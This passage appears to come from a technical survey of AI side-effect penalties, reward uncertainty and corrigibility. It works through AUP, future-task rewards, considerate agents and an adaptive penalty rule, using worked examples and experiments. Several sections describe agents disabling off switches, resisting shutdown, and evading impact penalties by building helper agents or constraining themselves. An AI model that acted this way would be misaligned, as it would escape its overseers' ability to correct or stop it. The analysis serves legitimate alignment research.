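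Lindner and colleagues describe the same problem in chaotic surroundings, where even walking across a room might eventually change the weather. The problem grows with the agent's ability, because an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions in more detail foresees more of these changes. Weakening its predictions wouldn't solve this, because it needs them to avoid real side effects. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's action, rather than two exact histories, so that changes random events could equally well have caused largely cancel out. In 2021 they knew of no penalty that did this in practice.

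Armstrong and Levinstein prefer exempting the intended effect from the penalty to lowering λ until the AI does something useful. In one example, two AIs must aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one, and each is penalized only for the effects it would have if the other were switched off. The laser would miss with only one of the coordinates, so each AI can supply its own at almost no penalty, and λ can stay high. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is running.

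### What λ did in the AUP experiments

In the grid worlds, a designer could calculate an upper limit for λ in advance. Reaching the goal square earns a reward of 1 but ends the episode, which incurs a penalty of λ, so the net reward is 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the model-free agent never reached the goal. The limit was the same in every world with a goal square and for every random set of auxiliary goals, because AUP divides the penalty by the auxiliary goals' total value. If the reward for reaching the goal square had been 10, the limit would have been 10.

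The lower limit was harder to predict. In Options, the world with the crate, side effects began to appear as λ became small. In Correction, the model-free agent left its off switch alone only when λ was above 1, so no single value let it both accept shutdown there and reach the goal in the other worlds. The planning agent's lower limit in Correction was about 0.5, so its usable range was about 0.5 to 1, which includes the default of 0.67.

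In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues tried final λ values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 on the pattern-building task. The agent was more conservative at 0.5 than at the default of 0.1, and it stopped moving entirely as λ rose further. Setting λ too high therefore led to inaction rather than harm, as it had in the grid worlds.

The SafeLife researchers raised λ steadily during training rather than starting high and reducing it. If the penalty is too heavy at first, the agent has no time to adapt what it has learned about the task and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. A gradual increase lets it learn the task and then find a less damaging way of doing it. But starting high is meant to keep people safe during tuning, so the SafeLife schedule makes sense only where early damage doesn't matter.

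### Adjusting λ after each loss

Overman and Bayati propose a rule that keeps adjusting λ while the agent works. At each step of their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, the agent chooses from a list of actions that always includes a baseline such as waiting. A set of evaluators scores every action. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and the baseline's, and the agent takes the action whose value minus λ times its penalty is highest.

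Someone then reports the loss ℓ_t, a number from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst harm. The designer chooses a target α for the average loss and a step size η, and the rule sets

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

When α and η are both 0.1, a harmful step raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. One harmful step therefore balances nine harmless ones, for an average loss of 10%.

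The guarantee follows from adding up all the updates. After steps 0 to t, λ has moved from λ₀ by η times the sum of (ℓ − α), so the average loss is exactly

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda_{t+1} - \lambda_0}{\eta\,(t+1)}$$

Let λ̄ be a value high enough for the agent to choose the baseline in every situation. If the baseline never does harm, λ can only fall once it has reached λ̄, so it never rises more than one step above it. The average loss is therefore at most

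$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

provided λ₀ is no more than one step above λ̄. The second term shrinks as the agent keeps working. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen.

If the three-action robot faces the same choice repeatedly, with λ starting at 0, it takes the harmful action 22 times in a row before λ is high enough to make it careful. After that, λ falls by 0.01 per step until the robot does harm again, then rises by 0.09, and the cycle repeats. The robot does harm in 30 of the first 100 steps, just under the formula's limit of 32, and in one of every ten steps after that.

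So the rule finds the narrow range that the increments of 0.5 missed, without anyone having to know where it is. But λ doesn't stay there, because each harmless step lowers it. A robot that could have been careful forever therefore keeps returning to the harmful action until it has used up its allowance. A target of zero would end the cycle, but then λ could never fall, so a robot that started out doing nothing would never do anything.

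As written, the rule also lets λ drop below zero after a long harmless period, which would turn the penalty into a bonus for causing change. A designer can prevent this by keeping λ at or above zero, as Overman and Bayati do in one of their experiments.

### When the guarantee holds

The proof requires a baseline that never does harm. If the baseline itself causes losses, as doing nothing would in a moving car, raising λ only pushes the agent towards those losses.

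The penalty also has to be above zero for every departure from the baseline. If the evaluators give a harmful action the same scores as waiting, no λ can deter it. Under the rule, each loss would raise λ further, which would suppress the robot's other actions but not the harmful one. The problem is milder if the scores differ slightly. If the harmful action's penalty in the three-action example were 0.5 instead of 5, preventing it would require a λ of 20 if the careful action were unavailable, far above the 2.14 at which the careful action stops being worthwhile.

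Finally, someone has to observe the losses. Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to D steps adds at most D/(t + 1) to the bound. Random errors in the reports also matter less over time if they average out to zero, but errors that lean one way have a lasting effect. If a family notices only half of the harm its robot does, the rule holds the harm they notice at 10%, so the real rate settles at 20%.

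### A text game and a changing grid world

Overman and Bayati tested the rule in two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that rewards players for reaching objectives and labels unethical choices. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each action's likely reward. Five evaluators, all using the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the actions for harm, honesty, respect for autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no "do nothing" action, so the baseline was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. Each result is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

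| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The violation rates stayed close to their targets. The largest overshoot was at the 5% target, and Overman and Bayati attribute it to runs too short for the second term of the bound to disappear. A 15% target did not reduce reward in the first game, but even that target reduced it by about a fifth in the second.

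Claude Sonnet 4.5 also classified, in separate calls, which actions were violations. The baseline's rate of 0% is therefore true by definition, and the other rates measure harm as classified by the agent's own model. Any harm the model missed would not have raised the reported loss or λ.

Overman and Bayati compared the rule with AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2 in a grid world that the agent had to cross. Eight species of animal lived there, plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Each species had its own auxiliary goal, so the penalty covered exactly the harm in question. The loss was 1 whenever the agent entered a cell containing animals, and the target was 22.5%. They then ran each agent once per season for 70 steps, from the same starting conditions, and counted the animals harmed.

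| Season | Fixed λ: animals harmed | Adjusted λ: animals harmed | Fixed λ: longest wait | Adjusted λ: longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 88 | 61 | 24 steps | 14 steps |
| Winter | 19 | 55 | 33 steps | 12 steps |

In summer, the agent with an adjusted λ did less harm and waited less than the agent with a fixed λ. In winter, it explored 36 cells, compared with 19 for the fixed-λ agent, and harmed nearly three times as many animals. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off, because each winter cell holds fewer animals and the extra exploration earns more reward. Yet over both seasons it harmed 116 animals, compared with 107 for the fixed-λ agent. The rule controls how often a step does harm, and counts a step that harms one animal the same as one that harms five. With a single run per season, either difference could also be luck.

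Longer runs give better evidence. In five runs of 1,000 steps for each method, the agent with the adjusted λ did harm in 22.9% of steps and the agent with the fixed λ in 22.5%. The agent with the adjusted λ earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62, and its rate of harm varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.3. A fixed λ can give about the same average rate of harm, but someone has to find the right value first.

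### A rate is not a safeguard against one disaster

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method suits a long-run rate of harm better than extremely rare catastrophes, and they recommend also monitoring individual actions. The rule raises λ only after a loss, so it can't prevent the first irreversible mistake, which was AUP's purpose. A robot might work harmlessly for thousands of steps, with λ falling slightly at each one, until λ is low enough for the robot to start a fire. Because the loss can't exceed 1, the fire would raise λ by no more than the worst everyday accident would.

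## Auxiliary goals that miss what people value

Even a designer who can try every value of λ may fail, because the penalty may measure the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant. It gets a reward for production and a penalty for each kilogram of waste it releases. Several reactions make the same product, but some leave harmless waste and others leave toxic waste.

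Suppose there are two reactions.

| Choice | Production reward | Waste | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction A | 10 | 4 kg, toxic | 10 − 4λ |
| Reaction B | 10 | 6 kg, harmless | 10 − 6λ |
| Close the plant | 0 | None | 0 |

The people who live nearby want reaction B. Without a penalty, B would tie with reaction A, the poisonous one, and the system might choose B by chance. With the penalty, A scores 2λ higher than B, so the system prefers A at every positive λ. When λ rises above 2.5, A scores below zero and the plant closes, so no penalty coefficient leads the system to choose B.

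Changing what the penalty measures solves the problem. If a toxic kilogram counts w times as much as a harmless one, B beats A whenever w is more than 1.5, and the plant stays open as long as λ is below 1.67. The designer doesn't need an exact figure for w, but does need to know which waste is toxic.

Lindner and colleagues add that a penalty on all change would discourage the system from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it could do so at no cost.

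### What random goals fail to register

AUP measures side effects by changes in the value of auxiliary goals rather than in physical units such as kilograms, so it misses any harm that leaves all of those values unchanged. With randomly generated goals, it is most likely to detect a harm that destroys many options at once. A crate stuck in a corner, for example, rules out every arrangement with the crate somewhere else.

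In 2022, Turner and colleagues scored agents on 1,000 random true rewards, and the results depended heavily on the type of harm. In Options, the world with the crate, the AUP agent beat the unpenalized agent on 78% of the rewards. Its average lead was 15.6 points, and the highest possible score is about 250. In Damage, where the side effect is bumping into a person, it won on only 49%, and the median difference was close to zero.

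Turner and colleagues are unsure why the two worlds differ. One possible reason is that bumping into someone leaves most of the agent's own options open. The test also favoured AUP, because the 1,000 true rewards came from the same distribution as its auxiliary goals. A family's true reward is much less like a random set of scores. But AUP still kept the agent from bumping into the person, so even a harm that has little effect on most random goals can produce a large enough penalty when the agent loses little reward by avoiding it.

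Narrow harms are easier to miss. Suppose a room has 1,000 possible arrangements, and an orchid is alive in only ten of them because it needs a particular spot by the window. If the robot lets the orchid die, it can no longer reach those ten arrangements. The best arrangement for a random goal is among the ten only 1% of the time. The chance that at least one auxiliary goal loses its best arrangement is 5% with five goals and 26% with 30. On average, the goals lose about 0.001% of their value when the orchid dies, which is too little to deter the robot from letting it die.

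Some harms are reversible for the robot but not for the people around it. If a robot tidies a child's inhaler onto the top of a cupboard, the child can't reach it, but the robot can take it down again in a few steps, so its ability to achieve its auxiliary goals barely falls. One version of relative reachability ignores travel time and, as Krakovna and colleagues explain, penalizes only irreversible changes. Under that version, the robot would receive no penalty for moving the inhaler.

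Finally, an auxiliary goal can't reflect a harm that never affects what the goal scores. The SafeLife agent's goal was computed from an image of the screen, so it could reflect only what the image showed. If the chemical plant's auxiliary goals depend on sensors that weigh waste without analysing it, they score a kilogram of toxic waste the same as a kilogram of harmless waste. The toxic waste might kill fish downstream, but the penalty includes this only if the system can observe the river and predicts the deaths within the period it considers. Similarly, if a household robot's auxiliary goals score only the state of the room, the penalty misses the harm of sending a stranger a recording of the family, because the room doesn't change.

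### Paying the agent to keep future tasks possible

A designer can replace arbitrary goals with tasks that someone might plausibly want done. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same place. A robot that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it the next day. Their method therefore adds a reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks:

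$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

In each future task i, the agent must reach one particular state, and F(i) is the probability that task i will be next. N_i(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i from state s. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a task ten steps away is worth 0.90 and an impossible one is worth 0. β sets how much future tasks count compared with the current one, so it plays the same role as λ and is not a measure of human noise. The factor D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

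The penalty for a harm now depends on F. Krakovna and colleagues give every possible goal state the same probability. They argue that simple tasks of this kind can represent more complicated ones, because an agent that keeps each of two vases intact can also do a task that needs both.

If all goal states are equally likely, the reward the robot loses by letting the orchid die depends on how the designer describes the world, not on how much the family likes the orchid. In the room with the orchid, the plant is alive in ten of the 1,000 goal states. Ignoring travel time, letting it die loses the robot 1% of the future-task reward, or 0.01β. If the designer instead treats all 990 arrangements with a dead orchid as a single state, there are only 11 goal states and the loss rises to 0.91β.

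A large β can make up for a small probability, but the current task limits how large β can be. Suppose the robot's task is to make an omelette for a reward of 1, and breaking the eggs rules out 20% of future tasks. The robot makes the omelette only if 0.2β is less than 1, so β must be below 5. The orchid is then worth less than 0.05 to the robot, so the robot will let it die to save a little time.

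Turner and colleagues later showed that the method approximately solves a special case of their assistance game, in which the true reward is 1 in a single randomly chosen state and 0 everywhere else. They acknowledge that the right distribution over rewards is hard to specify. They think existing side-effect methods are fairly insensitive to that choice, but leave a fuller theory to later work.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds and estimated the reward from a sample of ten future tasks. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode. In the last two worlds, the agent collected coins and could reach them faster by pushing boxes against walls.

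| Extra reward | Vase on the shortest path | Box in the way | Two boxes and two coins | Three boxes and three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, exact values | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| For future tasks, values from a neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The agent rewarded for being able to return to the starting state had no reason to be careful once its task made returning impossible, as collecting a coin did because the coin disappeared. The future-task agent still had a reason to go around the boxes, since some future tasks involved moving them. The exact method prevented every side effect in the worlds where it could run. The neural network version could run in a larger world, but about a third of the side effects remained there.

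In a separate world, the agent took a dish of sushi away from a diner to keep it available for future tasks, until the researchers made the agent ignore tasks that would have become impossible anyway. They chose the highest β that still let the agent do its current task, so they didn't need a hidden score to tune β. But they drew the future tasks from states that included all the vases and boxes, so the experiments don't test a harm that no future task involves.

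### Whose options the penalty protects

Relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method all measure what the agent itself can do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already warned that avoiding side effects is only a stand-in for avoiding harm to others. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the objection again, noting that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. It proposes that the agent first rule out actions that aren't acceptable for the person they affect, then pursue its own objective among the rest.

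The agent's options and people's options often depend on the same things. Neither a person nor a robot can put flowers in a broken vase. But their options can also differ, as with the inhaler on the cupboard or a locked drawer to which only the robot has the key. Turner and colleagues acknowledge a more serious case. An agent that preserves its own abilities in a world it shares with people might stop them from correcting it, or travel so far away that they can't easily reach it. AUP's penalty on gains in ability discourages some of this behaviour, but it still measures the agent's abilities rather than people's.

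Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that preserving people's long-term agency may be a more robust standard for safe AI than following their intentions. To apply such a standard, an agent must estimate what other people will be able to do after it acts.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, build this estimate into the reward. While the agent works, it receives its ordinary reward r₁ multiplied by a coefficient α₁. When its task ends in state s′, it receives

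$$\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s')$$

Each V is a possible description of the reward someone else can expect from that state onwards, given their own abilities, and P(V) is its probability. The *caring coefficients* α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and other people's future rewards, respectively. Without discounting, the basic future-task method is a special case in which every V describes what the agent itself could achieve.

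In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a factory. They shared a single key, each step reduced reward by 1, and the second agent lost 100 if it couldn't finish. Both acted at the same time, and the first agent's reward included the second agent's reward, weighted by α₂.

| α₂ | What the first agent did | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Left with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
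| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returned the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Let the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key took the first agent one extra step and saved the second agent 90, so α₂ only had to be more than 1/90. The designer therefore had a much wider range of safe settings than in the three-action example. Raising α₂ above 1 did not change the total, because it only moved a loss of 8 from one agent to the other.

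Other experiments showed that the coefficients also determine whose interests matter most. In one, the shortest path to an exit crossed someone's garden, and the owner lost 20 whenever anyone walked through it. An agent that gave the owner no weight crossed the garden. When the owner counted as much as the agent itself, the agent went around. When the owner counted ten times as much, the agent gave up 50 to build a fence, which forced a third person to take the longer path too.

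How the agent combines people's interests also matters. In a world where several other agents wanted to play with a doll, an agent that maximised their average reward left the doll near most of them. One that considered only the worst case put it where the most distant agent had a shorter way to go. A third version was penalised for making anyone worse off but not rewarded for making anyone better off. It left the doll where it was, because moving it would have harmed one of the others.

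### The need for a model of other people

These agents received accurate information about the others. In the garden and doll experiments, the researchers trained the other agents first and then gave their value functions to the acting agent. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they have not addressed how to obtain a realistic distribution over such functions. They suggest observing people, asking many of them, or running simulations. They also warn that if the distribution is wrong, designers may believe an agent is protecting people's wellbeing when it isn't.

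If the agent's model of other people's rewards includes the garden owner's wish to reach the exit but leaves out the garden, the owner's predicted reward is the same whichever path the agent takes. The agent then crosses the garden however large α₂ is. The feature is now missing from the agent's beliefs about what other people can gain or lose, rather than from its beliefs about its own goal. Different people's rewards may also be on different scales, so someone whose losses are measured in hundreds can outweigh several people whose losses are measured in ones.

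A less detailed model is sometimes enough. In another experiment, five other agents needed a key to collect packages from a mail room, but some of them couldn't enter every room where the acting agent might leave it. The acting agent considered only how many of the others could reach the key. With α₂ set to 1, it left the key in the nearest room, which two of the five could enter. With α₂ at 5, it chose a room open to four, and with α₂ at 25, it walked to the common area, which was open to everyone. The agent needed a model of who could enter each room, but not of how much anyone wanted a package.

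Some methods try to avoid modelling people's goals. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe one in which an agent estimates another agent's reward by imagining that they had swapped places. This works only if the two share some rewards. A robot has no use for an inhaler, for example, so it could miss that a person values one. Another method, by Du and colleagues, rewards an assistant for increasing a person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much control the person has over what happens next. In some cases it helped people more than methods that first tried to infer their goal.

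Empowerment measures how much control someone has, regardless of what they want to control. Krakovna and colleagues note that it can stay the same if an agent makes one state unreachable and another reachable. A penalty for reducing empowerment would therefore not apply to the loss of the first state. A robot could throw away a family's photographs and give the family a set of paints, leaving them with as many options as before.

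### Does choosing better goals mean specifying values again?

On the AXRP podcast (2021), Victoria Krakovna said it was probably impossible to build an impact measure that is both useful and independent of human values, and credited the point to Rohin Shah. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, had given the example of an agent that deliberately steers a hurricane into an important city. Ordinary movements also change the weather, but the hurricane is different because people care about it. Lindner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AUP. A designer can choose auxiliary goals that reflect which side effects are worse, but those goals can be misspecified, as the original reward was.

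Part of the original problem therefore comes back, though in an easier form. In the chemical plant, any weight above 1.5 for toxic waste is enough, whereas a reward function that traded production against pollution would need a figure for how bad the pollution is. Some auxiliary goals are easy to name in advance, such as Nayebi's suggestion of one that is worth 1 if the shutdown switch still works and 0 otherwise. Including that goal can protect the switch without anyone describing the rest of what people value. Nayebi's proofs require the auxiliary goals to be sufficiently varied, but they don't depend on this particular one.

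A harm that nobody thought of is hard to prevent with auxiliary goals, because a designer who forgot that one reaction is toxic when writing the reward will probably forget it again when choosing the goals. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback which states or future tasks matter most. Feedback could correct the low weight on the orchid, but the agent would then need a model of the people giving it, and could misread them in the same ways as a reward-uncertain agent. If the description of the plant's states doesn't distinguish toxic from harmless waste, feedback on those states can't give the two different weights.

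Keeping some random goals alongside the chosen ones may catch things that both the reward and the chosen goals leave out. But because of the denominator in AUP's penalty, each extra goal reduces the weight of the others. Suppose one goal needs the vase intact, 30 others are unaffected by it, and all 31 are worth 10 if the robot does nothing. Breaking the vase reduces the first goal to 0, which gives a penalty of λ/31. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is about 0.02, so the robot breaks the vase to take a shortcut worth 0.2. λ would have to be above 6.2 to deter it. A designer could penalize the largest change in any single goal instead of the average, but then one irrelevant goal might be enough to stop the robot from doing its job.

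## The two approaches under the same errors

Reward uncertainty can fail when a feature is missing, and an impact penalty can fail when an auxiliary goal is missing. No published experiment appears to have compared the two methods when both lacked the true reward. The early comparison with the vase and the toy train came close, but the robot that inferred the reward had a feature for broken vases. Turner's thesis connects the methods in theory by treating side-effect avoidance as maximising expected reward under uncertainty about the reward, but its experiments don't include a robot that infers the reward from human behaviour. For now, the comparison has to rely on a worked example.

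Suppose a robot delivers a box across a family's garden. The short route earns 10 but ruins a bed of plants, so its true value is −40. The long route is worth 7, and waiting is worth 0. The mother watches the robot as it heads for the bed. If the plants matter to her, she orders it to stop 95% of the time. If they don't, she mistakenly gives the order 5% of the time.

### One flower bed, two agents

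In the first case, a reward-uncertain robot has no hypothesis that mentions plants. Under all its hypotheses, the short route is worth 10 and a stop order has a probability of 5%, so the order doesn't change the robot's posterior. The robot treats the order as a false alarm and drives on, because it would lose 10 by stopping. The family ends up 47 worse off than if the robot had taken the long route.

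Now suppose the robot gives a probability of 1% to the plants mattering. Before any order, it values the short route at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 40 = 9.5, so it sets off towards the bed. When the mother orders it to stop, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{plants matter} \mid \text{stop}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.16$$

The short route is now worth about 2, and the robot switches to the long one.

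One order is enough for any prior above about 0.34%. A robot with a prior of 0.1% needs two orders, and one with a prior of one in a million needs four, provided it treats each order as independent evidence. A low prior is therefore a manageable error if the mother can repeat the order before the robot reaches the bed, but no number of orders is enough if the prior is zero.

The robot's response also depends on how reliable it thinks she is. At a prior of 1%, a single order changes its route only if the robot estimates her false-alarm rate at below about 15%. *The Veto Variable* notes that behaviour alone can't reveal both what people want and how rationally they choose, so the designer has to supply part of the answer.

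The robot with the 1% prior obeys the order, but it would still disable a button that switched it off for the day. It values disabling the button at 9.5 and leaving it in place at 9.4, because a false alarm would stop the whole delivery. The robot would leave the button alone only if its prior on the plants were above 1.3%.

The penalty agent doesn't consider what the order might mean. Suppose its auxiliary goals involve the plants, so that the penalty, before multiplying by λ, is 6 for the short route and 1 for the long one. The short route then scores 10 − 6λ and the long one scores 7 − λ. The robot takes the long route for any λ between 0.6 and 7, even if the mother is out.

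If none of the auxiliary goals depends on the plants, both routes have a penalty of 1, so the short one scores 3 more whatever λ is. The robot ruins the plants when λ is below 10 and does nothing when λ is above 10. Adjusting λ after each loss, as Overman and Bayati do, could protect the next bed only by making the robot do nothing.

The goals can also be partly sensitive to the plants. With λ at 2, the robot avoids the short route only if that route's penalty is above 2.5. If the penalty is below 1.43, no value of λ makes the robot take the long route. The designer therefore has some room for error, but the loss jumps from 0 to 47 once the error exceeds it.

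The table gives the average true value of each robot's behaviour, first if the plants matter and then if the bed contains only weeds. In both cases the robot can override the mother's orders.

| Robot | Plants matter | Only weeds |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 7 | 10 |
| Reward-uncertain, 1% prior on plants | 4.65 | 9.85 |
| Reward-uncertain, no hypothesis about plants | −40 | 10 |
| Penalty with λ = 2, goals register the bed | 7 | 7 |
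| Penalty with λ = 2, goals miss the bed | −40 | 10 |
| Penalty with λ = 12 | 0 | 0 |

The robot with the 1% prior falls short of 7 because the mother misses one dangerous trip in 20. If she never watched, the robot would ruin the plants every time. The penalty agent needs no supervision here, but it avoids the weeds as carefully as it avoids the plants.

### The three tests, and the price of caution

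Graceful degradation requires that the loss grow in proportion to the error, that the error be visible, and that people can still correct the agent. The garden example adds a fourth consideration, which is how much caution reduces the agent's performance when the specified reward is correct.

| | Reward-uncertain agent | Agent with an AUP penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in step with the error | A low prior costs a few extra orders. Leaving the plants out costs 47, or more if they are worth more. | Too high a λ costs at most 7. Too low a λ, or goals that miss the plants, costs 47 or more. |
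| Error shows | Repeated orders that no hypothesis predicts are a warning, if someone checks for them. | An idle robot is easy to notice. Goals that miss the plants give no warning. |
| People can still correct it | Only if their orders can change its estimate, or if a stop command works regardless. | If it foresees the shutdown and λ is high enough for the reward at stake. |
| Cost when nothing is wrong | 0.15 per trip from false alarms, plus the mother's time. | 3 per trip for avoiding weeds. |

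Neither method passes the first test when the plants are missing altogether. The designer makes the same small omission whether the plants are worth 50 or 50,000, and neither robot's behaviour depends on their value.

The reward-uncertain robot does better on the second test. Three stop orders in a row have a probability of 1 in 8,000 under every hypothesis that leaves out the plants. The robot may dismiss all three as mistakes, but a designer who monitors the probabilities can see that something is wrong. The AUP calculation doesn't predict human choices, so they can't contradict it, and the designer would have to notice the actual damage.

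The reward losses in the last row depend on the garden. If the long route were worth 9.9, avoiding the weeds would reduce reward by only 0.1. Turner and colleagues describe AUP's overhead in SafeLife as modest, and AUP clearly reduced reward in only one of their four tasks. A reward-uncertain robot with well-calibrated beliefs takes precautions only where it expects them to increase reward, so it should lose less reward when its hypotheses are right.

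### Is an AUP agent easier to correct?

Turner and colleagues concluded from the off-switch grid world that AUP agents are significantly easier to correct, and that this doesn't require a correct parametrisation of human rewards. The parametrisation is the formula that turns a parameter θ into a reward, and it was wrong in Carey's games. They also contrasted AUP with the 2019 robot that inferred preferences from the state of the room. The robot's method assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, whereas AUP makes no assumption about the reward's form.

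The claim is right about the penalty, which contains no θ and no model of a human. But the agent still weighs the penalty against the specified reward, which a wrong formula can make enormous. Carey's sign error turned a loss of 50 into a gain of 54. In AUP's usual version, disabling the switch to avoid an imminent shutdown carries a penalty of about λ. If a designer had chosen λ = 0.67 for rewards of about 1, a gain of 54 would easily outweigh that penalty. With AUP, the designer therefore doesn't need the right kind of reward function, but still has to know roughly how large the specified reward can get.

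Delayed effects limit the claim further. Suppose the robot turns on a garden hose that will drown the plants after 20 steps if left running. One step later, a robot pursuing an auxiliary goal that needs the plants could still turn the hose off, so turning it on hardly changes what the robot can achieve. The robot then leaves the hose running without penalty, because doing nothing never incurs one. The planning agent in the grid worlds compared futures nine steps ahead, so it would also miss this harm. Turner and colleagues found that the length of the comparison made no difference as long as it covered the relevant events, but a designer would need to know how long that is for harms that nobody has listed.

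The choice of baseline raises a similar problem. Turner and colleagues explain that each baseline makes a different assumption about how the world comes to suit people. A starting-state baseline assumes that the world already suits them, an inaction baseline that it will if the robot never acts, and a stepwise inaction baseline that it keeps adjusting to what the robot has done. Stepwise inaction avoided the problems that the other two caused in the grid worlds, but it ignores the running hose.

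How much a bad baseline matters also depends on how the penalty measures change. With a starting-state baseline, both AUP and relative reachability made the agent take the sushi off the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues found that a simpler penalty with the same baseline, based on how hard it is to return to the starting state, did not have this effect. The agent could never return to that state, so the penalty was always at its maximum of 1 and did not affect the agent's choices.

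Stepwise inaction has a further weakness when the mother stops the robot only because it is heading for the plants. Suppose the robot disables its switch before setting off. The penalty compares disabling the switch and then waiting with only waiting. Nobody would stop an idle robot, so it stays on in both cases, its auxiliary goals keep their value, and the penalty is close to zero. The grid world tested only a shutdown that was already going to happen, so it doesn't show that AUP keeps the switch working until someone needs it.

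### Getting another agent to do it

A more capable agent could avoid the penalty by building a helper. Stuart Armstrong developed this objection in 2020. In *Appendix*, a robot earns its reward when any robot stands on a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Teleporters line the corridor, and a robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on. This ability represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for standing on a red button, which the robot can reach only by teleporting.

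With a discount factor of 0.9, the auxiliary goal is worth 0.73 when the robot is two moves from a teleporter and 0.81 when it is one move away. If λ is high, the penalty seems to work, and the robot zigzags down the corridor so that it always stays two moves from the nearest teleporter.

Now suppose the robot can build a second robot from parts lying beside it. Building doesn't change the first robot's distance from the teleporter, so it incurs no penalty. The first robot then does nothing forever, also without penalty, while the second goes to the teleporter and jumps to the blue button. This is worthwhile whenever the walk would take at least three turns longer than building the second robot. If the first robot had to reach the button itself, the second could carry it there.

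*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows that with a stepwise inaction baseline, the builder only has to avoid penalties while it builds the helper, which it can do by programming the helper to do nothing for its first two turns. The builder's fastest way to achieve the auxiliary goal stays the same during those turns, and afterwards the helper has no restrictions. In the garden, the robot could build a cart that waits for two turns and then drives through the bed. Building the cart incurs no penalty, because a robot that wanted to save the plants could still stop the cart when it started moving.

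An inaction baseline is somewhat more robust. With this baseline, a helper lets the agent gain more power than the penalty would otherwise allow, but it doesn't let the agent lose abilities without a penalty. Armstrong concluded that helpers undermine AUP more than relative reachability, because AUP is meant to limit an agent's power, while relative reachability is meant only to preserve the agent's ability to reach many states.

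The objection also applies to agents without helpers. The penalty measures what the agent could do if it changed its goal, so it can lower the penalty by restricting its own future actions. In one of Armstrong's examples, a robot prevents itself from turning while it walks. It can then walk straight past the red button without becoming better able to reach it.

The designer might solve the problem by counting the helper's abilities as well as the agent's, but would have to define a helper. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling towards the blue button would do the same job, and that it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it had another goal. A reader of the longer post added that the penalty can't distinguish helpers from people. If the designer removes the comparison with doing nothing, the agent gains a reason to keep people from getting too good at achieving the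 auxiliary goals.

Turner replied that solving the problem in the first example was probably the main open challenge in impact measurement. One of Turner's proposals was to replace the auxiliary goals with the agent's specified reward and penalize gains in the ability to earn it. A helper that made the agent much better at its task would then increase the penalty. Armstrong answered that the agent could program the helper to restrain the agent for a turn, so that the agent's measured ability stayed level throughout construction. The proposal would also remove AUP's protection for anything the reward ignores, including the plants.

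None of the agents in the AUP experiments could build another agent, so their good results are weak evidence that AUP avoids this problem. It is also unclear how hard the trick would be with many varied auxiliary goals, since the helper would have to keep the agent's ability to achieve each one constant. Armstrong expected a sufficiently intelligent agent to manage it, or at least to reduce the penalty.

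### Ranking deference above the task

Both robots in the garden decide whether to obey using a calculation that may leave out the plants. A robot that took the short route but always stopped when ordered would have an average true value of −2 instead of −40, because the mother would stop it 95% of the time. It would need no hypothesis or auxiliary goal about plants. Several researchers have tried to design *corrigible* agents, which let people correct them or shut them down regardless of what the agents believe about the reward.

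Getting an agent to accept shutdown is harder than adding a rule to obey. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to stop a shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Nayebi proved that no single reward function makes an agent corrigible in every world where it can shut down, tamper with its reward, or reach disasters that its reward mistakenly favours.

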